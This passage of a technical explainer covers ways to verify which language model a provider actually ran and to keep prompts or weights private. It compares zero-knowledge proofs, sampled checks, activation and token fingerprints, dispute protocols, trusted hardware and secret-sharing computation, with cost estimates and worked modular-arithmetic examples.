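| H100 chips | 10^12 tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 110 tokens per second | About 105,000 |
| CPU cores for the provers | 24 per chip | 2.5 million |
| Ordinary memory | 290 GB per chip | 31 petabytes |
| Proofs sent to customers | 10^12 ÷ 1,024 × 18.78 MB | 18 petabytes a day |
| CPU cores for the customers' checks | 21 seconds on one core per proof | 237,000, running all day |

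Without proofs, processing the same tokens as prompts would take roughly 1,500 H100s, based on FlashProve's ratio of 72. Sending the proofs would require an average bandwidth of 1.7 terabits per second.

This estimate is optimistic. Under FlashProve's default policy, each proof checks only one token, so these machines would check about one token in a thousand. Real traffic has peaks, and shorter requests would require more proofs for the same number of tokens. A larger model would also need more chips. Solberg calculates that FlashProve's proving time is 0.56 trillionths of a second per token per active parameter, while Sable's is 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, which comes to about 0.61 if the model uses all its parameters for each token. At these rates, a model with 160 billion active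 parameters would need about a million chips.

The cost per token is easier to work out for Sable, because Solberg gives a rental price of $2.50 an hour for its graphics chip. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. A provider that charged less than this for Qwen2.5-32B would spend more on proofs than it earned from requests. At the same hourly price, SGLang's 1.06 seconds come to about 18 cents per million tokens.

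Nearly all the tokens in that comparison are prompt tokens, which a model processes much faster than it generates reply tokens. Long replies narrow the gap, since a proof costs about the same for either kind. When Solberg's serving program handles 32 requests at once, it generates 412 tokens per second with Qwen3-32B, at about $1.70 per million tokens. Proofs for that model cost about $21 per million, 12 times as much.

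### Longer contexts

Sable's proving time grows with the length of the text. It takes 92.5 seconds for one 4,096-token text, 253.1 seconds for four such texts in one proof, and 397.5 seconds for a single 16,384-token text. The last two proofs cover the same number of tokens, but the single long text has four times as many attention scores.

These three times are enough for a rough formula. If n is the length of a single text in units of 4,096 tokens, the proving time in seconds is about

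39 + 41.5n + 12n².

The first term is work shared by all the texts in a proof, the second grows with the number of tokens, and the third comes from attention. At 16,384 tokens, the third term is 48% of the total, consistent with Solberg's statement that attention is about half of the work. At 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 3.8 hours, or $9.50 at the same rental price, which is about $72 per million tokens. For a single text of a million tokens, it gives about 8.4 days. Both estimates assume a prover that can handle these lengths, but the present one runs out of memory at 32,768 tokens.

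The model's own attention computation grows in the same way, so the proving overhead doesn't have to rise with length. Measured against Solberg's serving program, the overhead fell from 50 at 4,096 tokens to 41 at 16,384.

Making the integer model more accurate by using 12-bit queries and keys instead of 8-bit ones would also slow proving, especially for long texts, because every attention score would need extra rounding and lookups. Solberg estimates that proving would take 1.30 times as long at 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long at 16,384.

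Long inputs are common because chat programs usually send the whole earlier conversation with each new message. In a conversation of 20 turns with 500 tokens each, the final text has 10,000 tokens. If the provider proves each turn separately, the proofs cover 105,000 tokens in total because each one includes all the earlier turns.

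## Cheaper checks by sampling, fingerprints and trusted hardware

A provider can avoid much of the work of a full proof by committing to the whole computation and proving only a random part of it. The provider must commit before it learns which part the verifier will check, because otherwise it could compute only that part honestly.

Suppose a fraction s of the steps is wrong. A randomly chosen step is correct with probability 1 − s, and k independent choices all land on correct steps with probability (1 − s)^k. The verifier therefore detects the error with probability

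1 − (1 − s)^k.

If s is 0.1, then 44 samples give a 99% chance of detection, because 0.9^44 is about 0.0097. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the computation, so sampling should save the most work on large models.

Sampling gives much less protection against small errors. One wrong step can change the reply even if the provider computes every later step correctly. If one step in 10,000 is wrong, checking 44 random steps would find it only 0.4% of the time. Sable can check its commitments with a small random sample because an error-correcting code spreads out every change, but the intermediate values of a neural network have no such code.

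Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured how much proving time sampling saves, using software based on DeepProve. They split the model into chunks, and the prover commits to the activations at every boundary. The prover then proves a few random chunks, along with the first and last ones, which tie the computation to the prompt and the reply. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model split into 47 chunks, proving five random chunks and the two end chunks took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all 47. A single wrong chunk in the middle would have an 11% chance of being sampled.

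For Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong proved the two end chunks and three random chunks out of 163, which took 1,259 seconds for a text of at most eight tokens. Running the integer model took another 13.5 hours on a CPU. The chance of catching a single wrong chunk between the ends was 3 in 161, or 1.9%, and raising it to 95% would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. Such a low chance can still deter a provider that faces penalties. They calculated that cheating would be unprofitable if every reply were audited and the penalty were more than about 54 times the gain.

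### Private retries

When a hash of the commitments selects the sample, a dishonest prover can keep changing one of its false values in private until the sample includes none of the incorrect steps. With s = 0.1 and k = 44, about one attempt in 103 succeeds. For GPT-2 on a laptop, Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt, so 103 attempts would take about 1.3 seconds.

The number of samples must therefore allow for retries. If a prover can make Q attempts and its total chance of success must stay below ε, then

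Q(1 − s)^k ≤ ε, or k ≥ ln(Q/ε) / −ln(1 − s).

For s = 0.1, Q = 2^64 and ε = 2^−40, this raises k from 44 to 685.

The verifier can avoid this increase by supplying a fresh random number after the prover has committed. Someone must also ensure the prover registers only one commitment per request. If it could register thousands and choose among them after seeing the random number, it could retry as before.

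### FlashProve-Next

FlashProve-Next, which Song released in November 2026, applies sampling to the floating-point model that a provider already serves. The provider first commits to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens. As the model generates a reply, the serving program records the inputs and outputs of every matrix product and attention step. The prover later commits to these records, and a hash selects which steps to check. Each step's chance of selection is proportional to the amount of computation it requires. The prover then shows in zero knowledge that each selected step is correct up to rounding. Unlike Sable, this design lets a provider keep both its system prompt and any hidden reasoning before the reply secret.

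To check a step, the prover recomputes it from the recorded inputs and calculates how much rounding could have changed the result. For example, storing a number in the common 16-bit format bf16 can change it by up to one part in 256, so a value of 3 may appear as anything from about 2.988 to 3.012. The bound depends on the sizes of the terms in the step. A fixed percentage of the result would sometimes be too small, because when large terms nearly cancel, the rounding error can be bigger than the result.

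These checks have to cover individual operations. If the prover recorded only the activations between layers, the possible rounding errors would multiply from one operation to the next, and the check would accept almost anything. For Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the typical bound on the rounding error for a whole layer was about 10^88 times as large as the change the layer makes to its input.

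However, accurate individual steps do not guarantee an accurate reply. Lim and Yong cite a construction by Or Zamir in which small deviations in each layer combine to steer a network's final result. Song does not claim that two acceptable runs produce the same tokens, and a provider can sometimes choose between tokens with nearly tied scores.

FlashProve-Next limits the fraction of the work that may be wrong, and applies the limit separately to processing the prompt, computing the reply and choosing the reply's tokens. With a single limit for everything, a bad reply to a long prompt could stay within the limit, because computing a 500-token reply to a 10,000-token prompt is only about 5% of the work.

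The default limit is one half. For Q = 2^64 and ε = 2^−40, this takes 105 samples for each of the three parts, or 315 in total. A limit of 10% would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. These counts are slightly higher than the formula gives because Song leaves room for other sources of error. If the random number comes from outside, 153 samples are enough for a weaker target of 2^30 attempts and an error of 2^−20.

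The proof guarantees nothing about errors below the limit, so a provider could get just under half of each part wrong in every reply without making the proved statement false. The samples might still catch the errors. If 10% of one part is wrong, 105 samples miss every error about once in 64,000 attempts, but a provider that can retry in private could make that many attempts.

The rounding bounds could also let a provider skip some computation on long texts. Attention gives most tokens very small weights, and leaving out the tokens with the smallest weights can change the result by less than the bound. With Qwen3-4B, Song calculated that a provider who knew these weights in advance could skip 12–15% of the computation at 4,096 tokens and 52–55% at 32,768. Recording one more number for each attention result lowered these figures to 6–8% and 33–37%.

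### Measured times and limits of FlashProve-Next

Song has produced complete proofs only for small models.

| Model | Samples | Total proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version | 315 | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER |
| Qwen3-0.6B, later version | 153 | 570 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s | RTX 6000D |
| Qwen3-4B, later version | 6 | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7.2 s | RTX 6000D |

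The first version took about 1,010 times as long as the model took to process the same 152 tokens, and the later one about 103 times as long as its model run. FlashProve and Sable have lower overheads, although they prove every step. Sampling's overhead may be higher partly because a 0.6-billion-parameter model runs so quickly that the fixed work in each proof dominates. The number of samples stays the same for larger models, so sampling could compare better on them, but no one has measured this yet. The Qwen3-4B test shows that the software runs at that size, but its six samples are far too few for the stated guarantee.

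A test on Qwen3-30B-A3B took only 1.49 seconds, but it covered one component, exposed some of the weights and did not connect the proof to the reply. Song has a zero-knowledge argument for the first version but not yet a complete one for the later version. To keep proofs from costing more than serving, Song suggests proving about 1% of replies.

Providers would also have to change their serving software slightly. By default, the widely used PyTorch library sometimes rounds partial sums to 16 bits. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, the resulting errors exceeded the rounding bounds in 2,268 of 3,024 rows, by a factor of up to 31. Keeping the sums and final scores in 32 bits fixed the problem and reduced throughput by 1–3%. FlashProve-Next also needs its own rule for sampling tokens, which reduced decoding throughput by 4–7%. Recording the intermediate values slowed the first version by 53–85%. A later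 method, tested on Qwen3-4B, slowed serving by 1–13%.

### Why a missing proof can leak information

When a proof fails because of rounding, the failure reveals something about the hidden activations. Song uses this argument against systems that prove an integer version of a model while the provider serves a floating-point version. If the two versions choose different tokens, the provider can't produce a proof. Whether they do depends on the model's internal values, so a customer could send many prompts and learn about those values from which proofs fail.

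Such failures break zero knowledge, because someone who doesn't know the activations could not fabricate a record in which the right requests fail. Even a failure rate of one in 2^20, or about one in a million, is too high for strict zero knowledge, because a customer who sent 2^20 requests would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure.

A provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model itself, but a value outside its permitted range can still prevent a proof. Reporting the failure as an outage would not help, because when it occurred would depend on the same hidden values.

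FlashProve-Next sets its rounding bounds wide enough that an honest run should never fail for numerical reasons, provided the chips and software stay within their declared rounding errors. In Song's tests, none of the 392,928 honest steps from two small models failed, nor did any of about 1.85 million matrix operations from five models with up to 30 billion parameters. The PyTorch problem shows that an ordinary setting can violate the assumption about rounding errors, so a provider would have to test each new combination of chip and software.

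### Checking a random path

The verifier can also recompute the sampled steps itself, without a cryptographic proof of each one. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, use this approach in a four-step protocol:

1. The provider runs the model, commits to all the activations with a Merkle tree and sends the commitment along with the output.
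2. The verifier sends a random number. It selects one value in the output, then one of the values that fed into it, and so on back to the input.
3. The provider reveals the weights and activations needed to compute each value on this path, and shows that they match its commitments.
4. The verifier recomputes these values and compares them with the revealed ones.

The protocol checks a path that passes through every layer and ends at the prompt, which the verifier knows. It doesn't check just one random value because two related models can differ very little in their early layers, so the check would often land where they nearly agree. Between Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the average difference was about 0.013 in the first transformer block and 0.267 in the last.

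For Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds, and opening one entry took about 0.007 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce its proof. Verification time fell from 2.36 seconds to 12.4 milliseconds, but the proof grew from 183 kB to about 3.4 MB.

The faster check gives a weaker guarantee. The formal argument covers only a provider that runs a noticeably different model and commits to the values that model actually computed. A provider that fabricates activations could confine the error to a single value. In a layer with 4,096 values, one path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding that error, so a 99% chance of detection would take about 19,000 independent paths. Anchuri and colleagues tried to fabricate activations for Llama-2-7B by numerical optimization, and each of roughly 3.5 million path tests detected the fabrication.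 This is good evidence that the check catches the methods they tried, but it does not rule out better ones.

The protocol also reveals some weights and activations in each proof. Anchuri and colleagues suggest hiding them with a zero-knowledge proof of the path alone, which should still be much faster than proving the whole model. The verifier must be online to choose the path, since a secure non-interactive version remains an open problem.

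### Fingerprints of activations and tokens

A verifier that has the weights can rerun the model and compare the results. As in DeepProve, one pass over the prompt and the finished reply is enough. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), this pass often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as decoding. The comparison needs a tolerance, because the results rarely match exactly. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different replies, even though every run always used the highest-scoring token.

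In TOPLOC, a 2025 scheme, the provider sends a compact record of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer. The record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, according to Song. The verifier recomputes the activations and accepts small differences. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as lower numerical precision.

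Activation-DiFR compresses a model's activations with a random projection, which combines many numbers into a few. With two reply tokens, it distinguished a 4-bit copy of a model from the original with an AUC above 0.999, where 1 means perfect separation. It sent 25–75% less data than earlier fingerprinting methods.

Activation fingerprints show that a text is consistent with a model's activations, but not that the model wrote it, because a provider can compute valid activations for any text. Token-DiFR addresses this by checking the choice of tokens.

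Many serving programs sample a token by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the one with the highest total. In Token-DiFR, the provider and verifier use the same seed, so they add the same random numbers. Suppose the verifier's highest total is 9.1. If the provider's token has a total of 9.0, the gap is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If its total is 5.0, the gap of 4.1 is suspicious. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

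More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR detected a 4-bit copy of the model with an AUC above 0.999. If the verifier knows the seed, the provider does no extra computation and sends no extra data. For open-weight models, a customer can use Token-DiFR today by asking for greedy decoding, which needs no seed.

The threshold comes from runs on hardware the verifier trusts. If the threshold must allow for several kinds of chip, small deviations are harder to see. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, accepting both A100 and H200 chips made a slight increase in sampling randomness harder to detect. A fingerprint therefore gives statistical evidence about a batch of tokens, and its error rate depends on how well the trusted runs represent honest providers.

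### Repeated execution with disputes

A customer can also send the same request to two providers and accept the reply if they agree. If they disagree, a referee can find which one is wrong without rerunning the whole model. Each provider commits to its intermediate results, and the referee asks both for their result halfway through. If these match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the range until one step is left, then recomputes that step. For a computation with a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds. Anchuri and colleagues include a protocol of this kind for neural networks.

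At least one provider must be honest, since two that collude can agree on a false reply. Both providers need the weights and the prompt, so the method doesn't suit a model that only one company holds. Xia and colleagues also note that a single party cannot check the result publicly, which a zero-knowledge proof would allow.

Honest providers must get exactly the same intermediate results, or differences in rounding would cause disputes. Verde, a 2025 system for settling such disputes, uses a library that always performs operations in the same order. According to Song, this slows 32-bit inference on one graphics chip by 58–98%, in addition to the computation needed to run the model twice.

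### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware requires neither a second provider nor an allowance for rounding differences. The processor signs a statement containing a hash of the program, and the processor's maker vouches for the signing key. The customer checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the expected program and then sends an encrypted prompt. This identifies the model only if the program also checks which weights it has loaded.

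The model runs at nearly its usual speed. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which protected execution reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. But the customer has to trust the maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from information such as timing or power use. A flaw in the chip could expose the prompt or allow a false signature. A zero-knowledge proof stays sound even if the provider controls all of its hardware.

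The table compares the methods for a customer who wants to check a provider's reply.

| Method | What the customer must trust | Does the verifier need the weights? | What stays hidden | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof (FlashProve) | Cryptographic assumptions | No, only a commitment | Weights, from the customer | At least 72 times the computing time of serving |
| FlashProve-Next | Cryptographic assumptions, for deviations above the limit | No, only a commitment | Weights, hidden prompts and reasoning, from the customer | 103 to 1,010 times one model run, for 0.6 billion parameters |
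| Random path | That fabricating consistent activations is too hard | No, only a commitment | Only the weights and activations off the path | Milliseconds of proving and 3.4 MB per proof |
| TOPLOC and DiFR | The verifier's own run and its thresholds | Yes | Nothing, from the verifier | One pass over the text for each check |
| Repeated execution | At least one of the providers | Only those for the disputed step | Nothing, from the providers | At least two runs with reproducible arithmetic |
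| Trusted hardware | The chip's maker and design | No | The prompt, from the provider; the weights, from the customer | About 3–15% of throughput |

When only one company holds a model's weights, a customer who needs evidence about a particular reply can choose between proofs and trusted hardware. Fingerprints can still help if the company gives an auditor the weights, prompts and sampling seeds.

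## Computing on secret-shared numbers

Trusted hardware can hide a hospital's patient record from the company that runs the model, but the hospital then has to trust the chip's maker. Secret sharing needs no special hardware. The hospital and the company split their numbers into random-looking shares, and two or more parties compute on the shares through every layer of the model.

### Adding and scaling shares

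To share a secret number between two parties, its owner picks a random number from 0 to 100 as the first share and subtracts it from the secret modulo 101 to get the second. The hospital could split x = 6 into 40 and 67, which add up to 107, or 6 modulo 101. Whatever the secret is, each share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so one share alone reveals nothing about the secret.

The parties can add shared numbers without exchanging messages. If the shares of y = 9 are 80 and 30, the first party adds 40 and 80 to get 19, and the second adds 67 and 30 to get 97. These are shares of x + y = 15. Multiplying by a public constant also requires no messages, because each party multiplies its own share. To compute 3x + 2, the first party computes 3 × 40 + 2 = 21 and the second computes 3 × 67 = 100, and the two results add up to 20. Only one party adds the 2, since otherwise it would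 count twice.

A matrix product with public weights uses only these operations. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts how strongly a secret drug candidate binds to a known protein. Two servers hold shares of the drug, and both know the model's weights. Each prediction takes about 2.6 million multiplications on the shares, none of which requires the servers to exchange a message.

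### Multiplying with a triple

In the hospital case, the company also wants to keep its weights secret, so the parties have to multiply two shared numbers. The product (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) expands to four terms. The first party can compute x₁y₁ and the second can compute x₂y₂, but neither holds both factors of x₁y₂ or x₂y₁.

Donald Beaver solved this problem in 1991 with multiplication triples. Before the computation starts, the parties receive shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. Neither party knows a, b or c. This is the whole calculation for 6 × 9:

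| | Value | First party's share | Second party's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 6 | 40 | 67 |
| y | 9 | 80 | 30 |
| a | 3 | 50 | 54 |
| b | 5 | 21 | 85 |
| c = ab | 15 | 90 | 26 |
| d = x − a | 3 | 91 | 13 |
| e = y − b | 4 | 59 | 46 |
| xy | 54 | 62 | 93 |

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y.
2. The parties exchange the results and add them up, so both learn that d = 3 and e = 4.
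3. Each party computes c + d·b + e·a with its own shares, and the first party also adds d·e = 12. The first gets 90 + 63 + 200 + 12 = 365, or 62 modulo 101. The second gets 26 + 255 + 216 = 497, or 93.

The two results add up to 155, which is 54 modulo 101. The method works because xy = (a + d)(b + e) = ab + d·b + e·a + d·e.

The parties learn nothing about x and y from the opened values 3 and 4. Each party knows only one share of a, so for all it knows, a could be any number from 0 to 100. If a is 3, x is 6, and if a is 47, x is 50. Both possibilities are equally consistent with d = 3. The parties must not use the same a to mask another number, because the difference between the two opened values would equal the difference between the two secrets.

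The same formula works for matrices. As *LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) describes, the parties prepare shares of random matrices A and B and of their product, then open X − A and Y − B. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) also uses matrix triples to avoid multiplying entry by entry.

Suppose X holds 4,096 activations for each of 128 tokens, and Y is a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. Multiplying entry by entry would take about 2.1 billion triples, with each party sending two numbers per triple. With a matrix triple, each party sends about 17.3 million numbers, roughly 250 times fewer. Nearly all of these are masked weights, which the parties need to exchange only once if they reuse B for the same weights and prepare a new A for every request. For each later request, each party sends 524,288 numbers, or 4.2 MB at 64 bits each.

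### Fixed-point numbers and truncation

Real protocols use a much larger modulus than 101. It is often 2^64, because 64-bit processor arithmetic already wraps around at that value. As in an integer model, fractions are multiplied by a scale and stored as whole numbers, so the parties must divide every product by the scale, a step called truncation. Pentyala and colleagues use a scale of 2^16, so without truncation a product of four factors would use all 64 bits for the fraction.

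Payman Mohassel and Yupeng Zhang showed in 2017 that two parties can truncate a shared number without communicating. The first party divides its share and rounds down. The second negates its share, divides, rounds down and negates the result. Suppose the parties are working modulo 256 and want to divide 20 by 4, with shares of 201 and 75. The first party divides 201 by 4 and rounds down to 50. The second negates 75 to get 181, divides and rounds down to 45, and negates again to get 211. The results add up to 261, which is 5 modulo 256.

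Usually the answer is either exact or off by one in the last digit. But if the shares add up to 20 without wrapping around the modulus, the answer is badly wrong. With shares of 8 and 12, the same steps give 2 and 195, which add up to 197. This happens about 8% of the time in this example. Modulo 2^64, the chance for a number below 2^40 is at most one in 8.4 million. But in a large model, a layer with 524,288 outputs would still have up to a 6% chance of containing such an error. Tang and colleagues use a different protocol that avoids these large errors as long as the numbers stay within a known range, but it takes an extra round of messages after every matrix product.

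### Comparing shared numbers

Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and computing softmax involves finding the largest of a list of scores. Both require comparisons, and a party can't tell from its own share whether a number is negative. Modulo 256, the numbers from 128 to 255 stand for negative ones, so 236 stands for −20. A party that holds 201 doesn't know whether the other share is 75, which makes the secret 20, or 35, which makes it −20. The sign depends on a carry from the lower binary digits of the two shares.

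**Oblivious transfer** is one way to work out the carry. A sender holds several items and a receiver picks one. The sender does not learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the others. For example, *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) uses it to fetch one model from a pool without revealing the choice.

To compare numbers this way, the parties feed the binary digits of their shares into an adder made of XOR and AND gates, and keep every intermediate bit in shared form. XOR gates need no messages. For an AND gate, the second party's shares of the two input bits have four possible combinations. The first party picks a random bit as its own share of the output and lists the matching share for each combination. The second party then gets the entry for its combination by oblivious transfer. A simple adder handles the digits one after another, which takes about 64 rounds for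 64-bit numbers. Faster adders take fewer rounds but send more data.

**Garbled circuits**, which Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s, avoid most of these rounds because the number of rounds doesn't grow with the number of gates. The first party gives every wire in the circuit two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each of the four pairs of input labels and shuffles the results. The second party receives the labels for the first party's input directly and those for its own input by oblivious transfer. Because it has only one label per wire, it can decrypt only one of the four encrypted labels at each gate, and it can't tell whether that label stands for 0 or 1.

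Garbled circuits require much more data, because a typical label has 128 bits and stands for one bit. Modern versions send no data for XOR gates, but still send about 32 bytes for each AND gate. A ReLU circuit has to add the two shares, replace a negative result with zero and split the result into new shares. For 64-bit numbers, this takes about 190 AND gates, or 6 kB. Jandali and colleagues describe XONN, a system that reduces the amount of data by restricting weights and activations to −1 and +1. Multiplication then uses only gates that require no data to be sent, and the number of rounds does not grow with the number of layers.

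**Function secret sharing** splits a function instead of a number. A dealer creates two keys, one for each server, and neither key alone reveals the function. Each server evaluates its key on the same public input, and the two results are shares of the function's output.

To find the sign of a secret x, the dealer picks a random mask r and gives the servers shares of it, along with keys for a function that tests whether a number is smaller than r. The servers open x + r, which looks random, and evaluate their keys on it. Take x = −20 and r = 90, modulo 256. The servers open 236 + 90 = 70. Since 70 is smaller than 90, subtracting the mask means borrowing from the top binary digit, so x is negative. For x = 20 they would open 110, with no borrowing, so x is positive. (The full formula compares only the lower digits and also takes account of the top digits of r and x + r, which are 0 in both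 cases.)

A key for 64-bit numbers takes about a kilobyte. With it, a ReLU takes three rounds: one to open the masked number, one to convert the shared bit into an ordinary shared number, and one to multiply that number by x. Each server sends 40 bytes.

Pentyala and colleagues compared function secret sharing with a simple adder on the same drug model. Function secret sharing cut the number of rounds per prediction from 1,549 to 37, and the data each server sent from 13.2 MB to 0.505 MB. In batches of 512, the time per prediction fell from 219 to 10 milliseconds. These figures exclude preparation. The model makes 12,624 comparisons per prediction, so each server also needs more than 10 MB of keys before the drug's shares arrive. Much of the traffic therefore happens before the prediction starts, when it doesn't delay the answer.

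### Homomorphic encryption in the linear layers

A client and a model owner can also multiply without a triple. Suppose the client holds 6 and the owner has a weight of 9. The client encrypts the 6 and sends it to the owner, who multiplies the encrypted number by 9, subtracts a random number, say 62, and sends the result back. The client decrypts it and gets 54 − 62, which is 93 modulo 101. The client now holds 93 and the owner 62, the same shares of 54 as before.

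After the first layer, the activations exist only as shares. The client encrypts its share, and the owner adds its share to the encrypted one before multiplying. A whole matrix product takes one message in each direction, but arithmetic takes far more computation on encrypted numbers than on shares. Comparisons are also difficult under encryption, so many systems use encryption for the linear layers and shares or garbled circuits for the rest. *FESC* (2026) uses shares for the non-linear steps of a model that processes long texts.

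### Who must not collude

If only the client and the model owner take part, neither has to trust an outsider, but without a dealer they must prepare any triples themselves. *SoK* (De Viti, Anand and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of MPC protocols, describes two ways to do this. One uses homomorphic encryption, much as above but with random numbers. The other uses oblivious transfer. To multiply its number a by the other party's secret bit, the first party picks a random r and offers r and r + a. The second party takes r if its bit is 0 and r + a if it is 1, and the first party keeps −r. The two parties now hold shares of the product. For 64-bit numbers, they repeat this for every bit and in both directions, so one triple takes 128 transfers.

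In the second arrangement, the hospital and the company send shares of their inputs to two servers, and a dealer supplies the random numbers. The servers must not pool their shares. The dealer never receives an input, but it must not work with either server, because a server that had the random number a could add it to the opened value x − a and obtain x. Preparing the random numbers can take longer than using them. In Pentyala and colleagues' work, the dealer needed 78 seconds for 512 drug predictions, and the servers needed about five.

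The third arrangement uses three servers, at least two of which must stay honest. It relies on replicated sharing, which splits a number into three shares and gives each server two of them. For x = 6, the shares might be 40, 20 and 47. The first server holds 40 and 20, the second 20 and 47, and the third 47 and 40. Any two servers together hold all three shares, so two that collude can recover every shared number.

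This duplication makes triples unnecessary. If the shares of y = 9 are 80, 10 and 20, the product xy is a sum of nine smaller products, and some server holds both factors of each. The first server adds up 40 × 80, 40 × 10 and 20 × 80 and gets 49 modulo 101. The second and third servers each add up three of the remaining products and get 60 and 46. The three results add up to 155, which is 54 modulo 101. Each server then adds a random mask to its result, chosen so that the three masks cancel out, and sends the masked result to one neighbor so that each server again holds two shares. In a matrix product, each server adds up all its terms for an output entry before sending, so it sends only one number per entry.

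The table shows what a layer requires in each arrangement, using the earlier example of 128 tokens and a secret 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix. The figures leave out truncation. The ReLU figure in the last row comes from a protocol in *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Arrangement | Who must not collude | Matrix product | ReLU on one 64-bit number |
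|---|---|---|---|
| Client and model owner | No one else is involved | One encrypted message each way | A few rounds and about 6 kB, with a garbled circuit |
| Two servers and a dealer | The two servers, or the dealer and either server | One round; 4.2 MB from each server, after one exchange of masked weights | Three rounds; 40 bytes from each server, plus a 1 kB key beforehand |
| Three servers | Any two servers | One round; 4.2 MB from each server | Two rounds; 88 bytes in total |

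Most protocols for neural networks support at most four parties, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*. Their protocol supports more by hiding several secrets in one random polynomial and giving each party the polynomial's value at a different point. During the computation, it sends as little as one-eleventh of the data that an earlier protocol of this kind required.

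### Why network delay matters

In every round, a server has to wait for a message before it can continue. Pentyala and colleagues estimate the total time as

computing time + rounds × delay + bytes sent ÷ bandwidth.

Tang and colleagues measured a delay of almost 35 milliseconds between servers in Southern California and Seattle. With that delay, the servers would wait about 1.3 seconds in total over the drug model's 37 rounds, or 54 seconds over the 1,549 rounds needed with the simple adder. Even the shorter wait is longer than the arithmetic for a batch of 512 predictions, which takes about 0.8 seconds. Each server also needs about 2.1 seconds to send its 259 MB for the batch at one gigabit per second.

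Larger batches reduce the delay per prediction because all the predictions in a batch share the same rounds of communication, but they don't reduce the bytes sent per prediction. Batching also can't speed up a single reply from a language model, because each token depends on the one before it, so the parties must repeat all the rounds for every token.

Delay can also offset some of the savings in arithmetic. Tang and colleagues replaced each large weight matrix in BERT, an early language model from Google, with two smaller ones. This reduced computing time by about 11.4%, but the second multiplication and its truncation added communication rounds, which offset 3.4 percentage points of that saving. They recovered some of the loss by skipping the first truncation and dividing by the square of the scale at the end.

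The best protocol therefore depends on the network. In tests by De Viti and colleagues, garbled circuits were the fastest semi-honest method for comparisons among three parties or fewer. But on a slow enough connection, a three-server protocol was faster because it sent less data, even though it also protected against malicious parties.

### Authentication tags against cheating

All the protocols described so far assume semi-honest parties, so a malicious party could alter its shares unnoticed. SPDZ, a protocol that Ivan Damgård and colleagues published in 2012, detects such changes with authentication tags.

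The parties hold shares of a random key, α, which none of them knows. For every shared number x, they also hold shares of the tag αx. Working modulo 101, suppose α = 7, with shares 70 and 38. The tag for x = 6 is 42, with shares 90 and 53. When the parties open x, each one multiplies the opened value by its share of α and subtracts the product from its share of the tag. For x = 6, the first party gets 90 − 420 = 74 and the second gets 53 − 228 = 27. These add up to 0, so the value passes. The parties commit to their results before revealing them, so no party can adjust its result to fit the others'.

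If the second party adds 1 to its share of x, the parties open 7 instead of 6, and the results are 4 and 90, which do not add up to 0. To hide the change, the second party would have to raise its share of the tag by exactly α. It doesn't know α, so it would have to guess, and its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 101. In a field with 2^128 elements, the chance is negligible.

The parties can update the tags as they compute. The tag of a sum is the sum of the tags, and to multiply a number by a public constant, the parties multiply its tag by the same constant. Multiplication with a triple also works if a, b and c have tags. But a cheater might corrupt the triples while the parties are preparing them. To check that c equals ab, the parties test the triple against a second one, which they then discard. A random multiplier prevents errors in the two triples from canceling out.

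The tags double how many numbers each party stores and computes with, and checking each usable triple requires at least one more triple. Working modulo 2^64 also makes the tags easier to forge. A cheater could add 2^63 to a number, and the matching change to the tag would be 0 if α is even and 2^63 if α is odd, so a guess would succeed half the time. A later version, SPDZ2k, adds s extra binary digits to every number, which lowers the chance to at most 1 in 2^s.

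De Viti and colleagues found that bandwidth can limit protocols of this kind, which stay secure even if most parties cheat, unless the task is mostly arithmetic. LowGear, which is designed to produce triples efficiently, was the fastest for matrix products. Tags also add messages between every pair of parties, so running time grows faster as more parties join.

Garbled circuits need a different defense, because the first party could encode the wrong circuit. In the basic version, the first party sends many copies, and the second party opens and checks a random selection. Reducing the chance of undetected cheating to 1 in 2^40 takes about 40 copies, which would raise the 6 kB for a ReLU to about 240 kB. Parties that run the same circuit many times can spread the checks over all the runs and need fewer copies per run.

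Most of these protocols stop when they detect cheating. A malicious party can therefore prevent the others from getting a result, and protocols can rule this out only if most parties are honest. Tags also do not prevent a company from supplying the weights of a cheaper model at the start. Only the parties that took part can check the tags, because outsiders have no share of the key.

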